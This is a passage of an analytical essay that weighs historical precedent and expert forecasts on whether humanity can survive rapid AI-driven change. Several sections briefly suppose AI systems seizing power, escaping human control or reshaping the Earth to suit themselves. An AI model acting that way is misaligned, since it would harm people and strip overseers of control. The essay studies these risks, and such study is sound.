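The mills also needed cotton, and enslaved people in the American South grew most of it. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860, partly because British factories bought so much of the cotton they picked.

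### 1870 to 1970

The century after 1870 provides the strongest support for the historical-norm argument. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that American daily life changed more in those hundred years than in any period before or since. In 1870 most homes had no running water, so women carried it. One study from the 1880s found that a North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year fetching about 35 tons of water. Light came from candles and lamps, and away from the railway people and goods moved no faster than a horse.

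By 1940 most American city homes had electricity, gas, running water and a sewer connection. There were almost no cars in 1900 and about nine for every ten households by 1929. Between 1870 and 1970, output per person rose about sixfold, life expectancy went from about 45 to 71, and the share of infants who died in their first year fell from around a fifth to 2 percent. The economist Robert Gordon thinks these inventions could happen only once, and that this is why growth has been slower since.

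This change was stranger than anything the internet has brought, and people welcomed most of it, but it was slow. According to Cowen, electricity took 40 years to spread across the United States. About half of American workers farmed in 1870 and about 4 percent did in 1970, so farming's share of the workforce fell by less than half a percentage point a year on average. At that pace, few farmers had to change jobs in middle age, and their children took other work instead.

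Black Americans got less of the improvement and got it later. In 1900 their life expectancy was about 33 years, compared with 48 for white Americans. By 1970 it had almost doubled, to 64, but was still about eight years below that of white Americans.

### How long the remedies took

Governments introduced most of the famous remedies for poor health and bad working conditions, but they acted late and usually under pressure from strikers, reformers or new voters. New machines did not bring these improvements automatically.

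| Problem | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Children work in cotton mills, from 1771 | Factory Act with paid inspectors, 1833 | 62 years |
| Cholera reaches Britain, 1831 | Public Health Act that makes towns provide sewers and clean water, 1875 | 44 years |
| Factory districts grow with few schools, from 1771 | Compulsory schooling in England, 1880 | 109 years |
| Wage workers have no income when ill or unemployed, from 1771 | National Insurance Act, 1911 | 140 years |
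| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 years |

The starting dates are debatable, particularly for schooling and insurance, since poor people lacked both long before factories existed. Other countries were sometimes quicker, as when Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883, while its industry was still young. But delays of decades are typical, and the 13 years between the first published warning about CFCs, in 1974, and the Montreal Protocol look fast by comparison.

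Many of the first reforms failed. Parliament limited the hours of some child workers in 1802 but provided no effective way to enforce the limit. A public health law of 1848 set up a national board with little power, and Parliament abolished it ten years later. Part of the delay came from cities filling up before anyone knew that dirty water spread cholera. The doctor John Snow showed this in London in 1854, but many experts took years longer to believe it.

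People came through earlier periods of rapid change partly because the problems also hurt those with the power to fix them. In the hot summer of 1858, the sewage in the Thames smelled so bad that members of Parliament, whose building stands beside the river, could hardly work. In 18 days they passed a law to pay for new sewers.

Mokyr, though cheerful about material progress, told Calcalist in January 2024 that institutional progress had not kept up with technology and that people had failed to learn how to avoid wars. He told Marketplace (2025) that "if institutions don't improve while technology improves", power goes to people who are likely to abuse it. In *Is Technology Our Enemy?* (2023), he also argues that technology advances faster than people's understanding of it, and that this gap may be humanity's greatest risk. Still, he doesn't seem to think AI itself is the main danger, since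 it isn't among the three existential crises that worry him most, according to Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49*.

The COVID-19 vaccine came faster. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain approved a fully tested vaccine that December. It helped that researchers had worked on related vaccines for years and that governments paid for factories in advance. So the delay can be short, at least when the remedy is a product that people already partly know how to make, but laws and treaties take longer.

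British cities could cope without a clear plan, and governments acted in time on ozone, because both problems grew slowly. The cities took decades to double in size.

### Two attempts at speed in China

China has tried very fast change twice, with opposite results. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward, which aimed to overtake Britain's industry within about 15 years. Millions of farmers left their fields to build dams or smelt steel in backyard furnaces. Local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain from the villages based on those reports. Most estimates of famine deaths by 1962 range from 15 to 45 million, in a population of about 650 million.

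After 1978, new leaders in China let farmers sell part of their crops and let private firms grow. The economy expanded by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades, doubling about every seven years. Hundreds of millions of people left extreme poverty, and life expectancy rose by roughly ten years. The growth also did serious harm, including air pollution that killed around a million people a year by the 2010s. But most Chinese people became much better off, and this happened faster than it had for the British or Americans.

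China's growth supports Altman's version of the argument more than any other precedent, because it was so fast. It is a limited precedent, though, because China was adopting power stations, vaccines and factory methods that other countries had already tested. Roodman treats such rapid growth as a temporary period of catching up.

The two episodes also suggest that surviving rapid change depends on being able to see and reverse mistakes, not only on how fast the change is. In 1959, reports of starvation either didn't reach the leaders or didn't change their plans until millions had died. After 1978, officials often tried a reform in one province and copied it elsewhere if it worked. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that, for much the same reason, no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine.

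### World wars and near misses

Industry also made it possible to kill on a new scale. The First World War killed around 20 million people and the Second around 70 million, about 3 percent of the world's population at the time. The wars had political causes, but armies couldn't have fought them without railways, chemical plants and mass production.

The wars of the twentieth century barely show on a graph of world population, because births outnumbered the deaths. But Poland lost about a sixth of its people in the Second World War, including about nine in ten of its Jews. The century can be called manageable only for the species as a whole or for the people who survived it.

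Nuclear weapons endangered nearly everyone at once. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, but another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to agree. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so.

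Most of the arrangements for managing nuclear weapons came after the worst nuclear crisis, the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and the first treaty to limit nuclear testing both date from 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. People got through the crisis with very little of this in place, thanks to leaders who backed down and perhaps to one officer on a submarine. According to Premise 3, societies adapted, but in this case most of the adaptation came after they had survived the crisis.

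Such adaptations can also lapse. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran out in February 2026.

### The Americas after 1492

The worst case for the historical-norm argument began when Europeans reached the Americas. Estimates of how many people lived there in 1492 run from about 8 million to more than 100 million. In 2019, Alexander Koch and colleagues combined many regional studies, put the number at around 60 million, and concluded that about 90 percent of them had died by 1600. Those deaths would amount to roughly a tenth of the world's population.

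Smallpox, measles and influenza probably killed more people in the Americas than anything else did after Europeans arrived. The people living there had never been exposed to these diseases and had no immunity to them. Conquest made the epidemics deadlier, because people who had lost their land or were forced by the Spanish to work in mines were often hungry and had nobody to nurse them or bring in the harvest. In 1492, perhaps several hundred thousand Taíno lived on Hispaniola, where Columbus founded his first settlement. A Spanish chronicler thought fewer than 500 were left by 1548, though some Taíno survived elsewhere or had children with the newcomers.

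The same contact greatly benefited people in Europe, Africa and Asia, who gained maize, potatoes and cassava. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian estimate that potatoes alone account for about a quarter of the population growth on those continents between 1700 and 1900. A historian in Ireland in 1800 could have truthfully written that the contact had fed millions.

The European conquest of the Americas is closer than the Industrial Revolution to the future that the argument about strangeness describes. The change was sudden, came from outside and reached almost every part of life, and the epidemics killed people without anyone intending it. But the conquerors often did mean harm, and AI-driven change might have no equivalent to indigenous people's lack of immunity. The conquest also did not end in extinction, and tens of millions of indigenous people live in the Americas today.

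The survivors lacked time. Smallpox reached Hispaniola by the end of 1518. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine against it in England in 1796, and in 1803, 285 years after the first epidemic, a Spanish expedition set out to bring the vaccine to the American colonies.

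## What past survival says about the future

The human species has survived everything so far, though some peoples fared badly. Supporters of the historical-norm argument can try to turn that record into a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Forecasters often start from a base rate and then adjust it for whatever is different this time.

### Two thousand centuries

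Human extinction has never happened, so a simple average would make the chance of it zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this problem. If something has happened S times in T trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that it happens in the next trial:

chance = (S + 1) ÷ (T + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every possible value for the chance of extinction per century is equally likely. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and died out in none of them. Under this rule, the chance of extinction in the next century is 1 in 2,002, or about 0.05 percent.

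One weakness of the rule is that its answer can depend on how people divide time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48 percent. Sevilla and Erdil's corrected formula avoids this problem. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is t ÷ (T + t). For human extinction, it gives the same 0.05 percent as before, because the record is so much longer than the forecast period.

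The starting date matters much more:

| Start of the record | Length | Chance of extinction in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 0.005% |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 0.05% |
| Arkwright's cotton mill, 1771 | 255 years | 28% |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 years | 55% |

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a forum post, recommends counting from when the event becomes much more likely. A building, for instance, can't collapse before it is built. This would favour the later dates for human-made dangers, but the last two figures shouldn't be taken seriously. The post explains that the rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives them a 50 percent chance in the first period. Someone who applied it at the start of 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb,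 would have given a nuclear war that year a 50 percent chance.

The post's remedy is to replace the 50 percent with a more sensible starting figure, taken from similar events if possible. The starting figure hardly matters when the record is long, but it almost entirely determines the answer when the record covers only a few years, as it does for advanced AI.

### A ceiling on natural risk

The best study of humanity's long record of survival is *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). It assumes that natural hazards, such as asteroids and volcanoes, cause extinction at a constant rate of μ a year, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 10 percent.

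Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk of human extinction is almost certainly below about 0.7 percent a century and probably below about 0.1 percent. Using the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the second limit to about 0.01 percent.

Other evidence fits these limits. Mammal species typically die out at a lower rate, and asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth only about once in 6 million years. Supervolcanoes erupt every 17,000 years by one estimate, more often than the second limit allows for extinctions. But people in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, so most such eruptions probably don't threaten our species.

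The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. That people survived for two hundred thousand years before nuclear weapons is no evidence of how long they can survive with them. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for the risk from natural hazards.

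The natural record can still help us assess dangers that are partly natural. Suppose someone claims that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing human extinction. They should be able to explain how modern conditions, such as air travel, have made the danger at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times, greater than it was for most of human history.

### Risks that people create

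No equally long record exists for human-made risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviews the research on them. By one estimate, a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, but it would be unlikely to cause extinction directly. Pollution, soil erosion and the loss of resources could greatly weaken civilisation, though ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it implausible that they would directly cause extinction. Expert judgments of the risk of extinction from engineered diseases range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 this century, which suggests that the experts have little evidence.

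The review describes three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. People could use it in war, it could speed up dangerous science faster than people can understand and govern the results, or people could lose control of a very capable system. The second is close to the argument about strangeness, but ÓhÉigeartaigh considers the third the most directly linked to extinction. The review therefore supports treating fast change as a danger, but gives less reason to think it would kill everyone unless AI took over.

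Some researchers try to make up for the missing record by extrapolating from smaller disasters. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that disasters that kill 1 percent of people happen about once in 50 years, and those that kill 10 percent about once in 500. If the pattern continued, a disaster that killed everyone would happen about once in 5,000 years, a risk of 2 percent a century. But at that rate, humans would have died out about 40 times in the past 200,000 years. So either the pattern breaks down before 100 percent, or such disasters were much rarer in prehistory.

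*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* extends earlier work that fitted 111 types of curve to past deaths from war and terrorism. That work estimated that the yearly chance of extinction from either cause is astronomically low. Estimates of this kind can differ widely because no recorded disaster has come close to killing everyone, so they depend on the shape of the curve where there are no data. They also all assume that future disasters will arise in much the same way as past ones, an assumption that people worried about AI dispute.

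### Only survivors can look back

Nobody can find their own species' extinction in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the record misleadingly reassuring. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past disasters that nobody could have survived to discover.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption every million years, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such worlds over a million years, 50 have no eruption and 50 have one, and people survive in only 5 of those 50. An eruption therefore appears in the past of 5 of the 55 worlds with survivors. Survivors who estimated the risk from that frequency would put it at about 9 percent, when it is really 50 percent. If eruptions always killed everyone, no survivors would find one in their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that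 people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this is a mistake. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts the arithmetic but points out that it omits the important evidence that people survived at all, which rarely happens in very dangerous worlds.

For example, suppose people have lived through 11 of these million-year periods, find signs of one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among worlds with survivors, finding exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, because if it is 1 in 11, survivors would usually find none. This is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But people are about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, these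 two facts favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as if eruptions were harmless.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen humans die out, while no human could have. But the Martian and humans know the same facts about past eruptions, so Thomas thinks they should estimate the same risk.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, makes a similar point with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, and survives the first round. Surviving is evidence that the player picked the safer gun, and so a reason to keep it for a second round. A player who always keeps the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1 percent for a player who switches. One commenter defended the view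 that survival is uninformative, but later withdrew the defence.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested their limits for this bias, in case humans needed a long time to develop the science to study their past. In their simplest model, correcting for it less than doubled the limits. If extinction were very likely, the few survivors would mostly be those who developed science quickly, so they would find that their species was young. The limits fail only if developing science takes an almost fixed amount of time. That seems unlikely, because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even the small correction is unnecessary.

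The debate isn't completely settled. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the bias does appear if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. The author considers that choice arbitrary. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that uses all the evidence a person has. Its main conclusions don't depend on which group of observers the person chooses, provided the group is large enough. They apply it to life elsewhere in the universe, not to extinction.

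Thomas's argument seems right about the species as a whole, so observer selection is a weak objection to the 0.05 percent figure. It is a better objection to the way people often use history. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notices that none has had a fatal heart attack. The finding is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher looked only for people who had lived to 100. It would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen the ten when they were young.

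Choosing examples of successful adaptation from countries that are rich today repeats the first researcher's mistake. A fairer sample would cover every society that existed in, say, 1492, including the Taíno of Hispaniola.

### Mammoths and island birds

A base rate also depends on the reference class, which is the set of cases people choose to count. Counting human centuries treats the next century as one more like the others. But AI could be more like a new and very capable species, and for many other animals the arrival of such a species was the fastest change they ever faced.

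Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) found in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* that the size of the human population predicted mammal extinctions over the past 126,000 years with 96 percent accuracy, while the climate predicted them no better than chance. Species that survived also declined. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the DNA of 139 living species of large animals to estimate that the total number of large animals fell by 92 to 95 percent in 50,000 years. On islands, small groups of settlers quickly wiped out many bird species by burning forests, hunting and bringing in other animals, according to *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*.

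*Warming, thresholds and extinctions* notes that scientists have argued for decades about how much climate contributed to the loss of large animals. But the pattern is hard to explain without humans. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* reports that losses were most severe where no earlier human species had lived, and milder in Africa and southern Asia, where humans had evolved over a very long time. A plausible explanation is that animals in those regions had time to adapt as people slowly became better hunters. If so, this is a real example of a rate threshold. It is also an example of extinction without malice, since the settlers wanted food and farmland.

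The comparison has important weaknesses. People can build AI, test it first and agree on a response, though they may do these things badly, whereas mammoths could do none of them with humans. The comparison also fits an AI takeover better than the argument about strangeness, because humans had their own aims. AI systems that worked faithfully for their owners would be more like a powerful tool that the mammoths controlled.

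Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, compares several reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes extinction:

| Reference class | Average estimate of extinction risk | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly capable species | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

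The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. The 6.7 percent is an ordinary weighted average, but a geometric average of the same figures, which gives less weight to the highest ones, is 0.5 percent. Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough exercise and offers the figures as a starting point. They are mainly useful for showing what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who puts the risk at several percent probably thinks of AI as something like a new species or a dangerous invention, while someone who puts it far below 1 percent probably thinks of it as one more hazard among many.

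### Who did the thinking

Suppose a bridge has carried 10-tonne lorries every day for 50 years. This is excellent evidence that it will carry another one tomorrow, but much weaker evidence that it will carry a 100-tonne load. A long record is most useful when the conditions that produced it continue. Statisticians call an important change in those conditions a structural break.

AI could bring such a break, because people did the thinking in every earlier case. Chemists discovered the threat to the ozone layer, diplomats negotiated the treaty and engineers found substitutes for CFCs. The steam engine changed how people lived, but it didn't help anyone decide what to do about child labour. If machines take over noticing problems and finding remedies, past successes will be evidence about a method that people no longer use.

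One reply is that every big change ended something that had always been true, so anyone can find some respect in which the present is new. Before the railways, nobody had travelled overland faster than a horse could carry them, and people coped when that changed. But the growth of machine thinking is a more important change than faster travel, because people used their own thinking to adapt to all the other changes, including the railways.

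A better reply is that the structural break could make people safer. People have often been slow to deal with harm, and Britain took 62 years to send paid inspectors into its cotton mills. Machines might have detected the harm to children sooner and suggested better laws, though Parliament would still have had to pass them. The break is therefore a good reason to trust the record of past survival less, but not, by itself, a reason to expect disaster. Anyone who predicts disaster also has to show that machines would manage the change worse than people did, or that people would lose the power to act on good advice.

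The break with the past is also gradual. In 2026 people still write laws, run governments and decide where to build power stations, even if AI drafts many of the documents. The historical record remains a fairly good guide to how those decisions will go over the next few years, but it will become less reliable as people hand more of them to AI.

### Faster than any earlier change

The historical record also shows that change has sped up. World output once took many centuries to double, but recently took about two decades. Somebody in 1750 who expected the next 250 years to be like the previous 250 would have been right that humans would survive, but badly wrong about much else.

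If growth keeps speeding up as it has in the past, change will become faster than anyone has lived through. If growth became ten times as fast, for example, output would double in about two years. In the nearest precedent, China after 1978, doubling took about seven years. History would then be better evidence that change will speed up than that people will cope with it.

People also survived each earlier jump in speed, and a supporter of the historical-norm argument could cite this as evidence. But there have been at most two large jumps, to farming and to industry, which are too few to tell us much about the next one. After two jumps without an extinction, Laplace's rule gives a 25 percent chance of extinction at the next, which is much too high to believe for the same reason as the 50 percent chance of nuclear war in 1950.

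The acceleration may not continue. The data on early growth are poor, and the world economy has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the decades before. If growth stays near its recent pace, earlier successes are a much better guide to the future.

### Mixing two kinds of century

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between treating the next century as ordinary and treating it as unique. They can give each possibility some weight:

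total risk = c × r + (1 − c) × b

Here c is the credence, or degree of belief, that the AI century will be unlike earlier ones, r is the risk of extinction if it is, and b is the base rate. With c = 20 percent, r = 10 percent and b = 0.05 percent, the total risk is 2 percent plus 0.04 percent, or about 2 percent. This is about 40 times the base rate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the AI century is different.

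| Credence that the century is different | Risk if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |

A longer survival record wouldn't lower the total much. If humans had survived for 20 million years instead of 200,000, the base rate would be a hundred times lower, but the total in the main example would still be 2 percent. The base rate matters only if the other part of the sum is very small. With a credence of 20 percent, even a 0.2 percent risk in a different kind of century would add as much to the total as the base rate does.

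A sceptic can answer that the 20 percent and the 10 percent are both guesses, and that multiplying them makes the result look more exact than it is. The total falls to about 0.13 percent if both are five times too high, and rises to 50 percent if both are five times too low.

The sceptic can also say that every generation could have made the same argument. People have often believed that they lived in exceptional times. If people in each of the past 2,000 centuries had correctly put the risk of extinction in their own century at 2 percent, humans would have had almost no chance of surviving this long. The argument therefore deserves suspicion, because it would have misled nearly everyone who used it.

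This is a strong reply to anyone who chooses the 20 percent figure arbitrarily. It is weaker if people have a particular reason to think their century is different, which hunter-gatherers 50,000 years ago usually didn't. A fairer test counts only the occasions when people had such a reason, and there have been far fewer of those. Freitas-Groff attempts this with a class of threatening inventions, though which inventions seemed threatening is a matter of judgment.

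None of those inventions has caused extinction, so the average estimate of 3.9 percent depends heavily on the starting assumption, as estimates from Laplace's rule do. If there have been 12 such inventions, Freitas-Groff's assumption gives a chance of 0.5 ÷ 13, or about 3.8 percent, that the next one causes extinction. With 80 inventions, it gives about 0.6 percent.

Past false alarms also rule out less than people might expect. If each of 12 inventions had carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, humans would have had a 28 percent chance of surviving them all. Freitas-Groff calculates that the risk from each invention would have to be about 31 percent, on average across the estimates, before the chance of surviving them all fell below 1 percent. The record of false alarms is therefore compatible with a 10 percent risk from the next frightening invention, and with one close to zero.

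People today have better evidence for the first input than most earlier generations had. They can measure how fast machine thinking is growing, and AI already does work that only people could do a few years ago. The second input has no comparable support, because it depends on how close the change would come to a survivability threshold and whether people would stop it in time. A sceptic could accept the 20 percent, put the second input at 0.1 percent and get a total of 0.06 percent, barely above the base rate.

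## How likely forecasters think catastrophe is

Anyone who thinks this century may be unlike earlier ones has to guess how dangerous it would be, and researchers have asked many informed people for such guesses. Typical answers for the chance of catastrophe range from about 0.1 percent to 50 percent, depending on who answers and the exact question. Nearly all the questions cover takeover, misuse and accidents as well as sheer change.

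### The 2026 expert panel

The best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, launched it in June 2025. The panel has more than 300 AI experts, about 1,400 members of the public, and about 60 "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events a year or two ahead. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026.

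One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered it for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert, with half of the answers above and half below, gave these chances:

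| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters think the risk by 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. This is good evidence that informed people take something like a rate threshold seriously.

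It's unclear how much of the increase comes from speed, because AI in the rapid scenario is also much more capable. An AI that surpasses the best humans would be better at seizing power or designing a virus, however long it took to build. To isolate the effect of speed, forecasters would have to compare two worlds in which AI reaches the same ability, one in five years and the other in fifty.

There is also a dispute about how slow the slow scenario is. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a forum post, called the panel's original version of the scenario "extremely aggressive". If forecasters still imagine fairly advanced AI when they read the scenario, the table understates the difference between rapid progress and a real standstill.

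The panel thinks smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such errors need no hostile machine, so they fit the argument about change well, but 50 deaths are far from extinction. Some forecasters thought early disasters would lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

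The same panel expects rapid progress to do a lot of good. Its forecasts for a rapid scenario, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, include a ten-year increase in life expectancy. So these experts seem to expect a very unfamiliar future in which most people probably live longer but the risk of disaster is substantial.

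They have also been raising their expectations of AI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, another of the institute's posts, reports that the share of experts who thought AI would most likely rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38 to 53 percent in about nine months. Some forecasts may already be out of date. In the panel's working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The panel gave its catastrophe forecasts three months earlier, so the rapid row of the table may deserve more weight now than it did then.

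### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, when AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them using several versions of its question about extinction. In the most quoted version, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the version, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). By January 2026, AI Impacts had published a reanalysis of this survey but no newer survey.

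The result is hard to use here because the question includes the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." A researcher who expects people to live comfortably under machines that make all the decisions could answer 90 percent without expecting anyone to die.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the survey for asking about extinction in a way that promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. Wording matters when people have no settled view. In one survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to about 1 in 15 million when researchers phrased the question differently. AI researchers have probably thought about the subject more, but building language models teaches them little about food supplies or how governments respond to emergencies.

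Before a public event at Harvard in 2026, attendees' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI was about 50 percent, but people who worry about AI were probably more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an overall estimate of 10 percent from 241 language models, made by 33 developers, that were asked nearly the same question. This is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from what people have written about it.

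### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much more time to think. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded people for accurately predicting one another's forecasts.

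Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as the lesser catastrophe. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its 10 percent estimate for the rapid scenario would imply an extinction risk of about 2.5 percent. This figure is only a rough guide because different people answered at different times.

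Some of the forecasters later said how their answers would change if AI advanced quickly. Superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, assuming either that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070 or that the world economy grows more than 15 percent in some year before then. AI experts' median rose from 2 percent to 6 percent assuming AGI, but only to 3 percent assuming fast growth. The experts seem to think the risk depends more on what AI can do than on how fast the economy grows, but only about 20 of them answered, so a few people could have changed the result.

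One argument in the tournament resembled the Human Fragility Argument. Some teams thought AI systems might alter their surroundings to suit themselves, for example by lowering the temperature, until people could no longer live on Earth. Other forecasters replied that millions of people live in very remote places and would be hard to kill.

### Benchmarks that fell early

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The table gives the average chance each group assigned to what actually happened:

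| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four surprises were independent, multiplying the chances would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to a single surprise. Treating them as one and using the average chances (24.6 and 9.7 percent) favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. The right figure is probably somewhere in between.

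This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about when powerful AI will arrive, but it has much less bearing on whether powerful AI would kill everyone. Even if AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1 percent, so correcting their timelines would still leave them far below the most worried experts. The same habit of expecting the future to resemble the present may explain both their slow timelines and their low estimates of danger, but test scores can't show whether it does.

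The other results give little help in deciding whose forecasts of long-term risk to trust. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underestimate every technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than simply predicting no change. Forecasters' accuracy about 2025 also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risk by 2100.

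### Twenty-two people who tried to agree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from April and May 2023 in which the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the study's funder and by people in the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

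After eight weeks of reading, writing and talking, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
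| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
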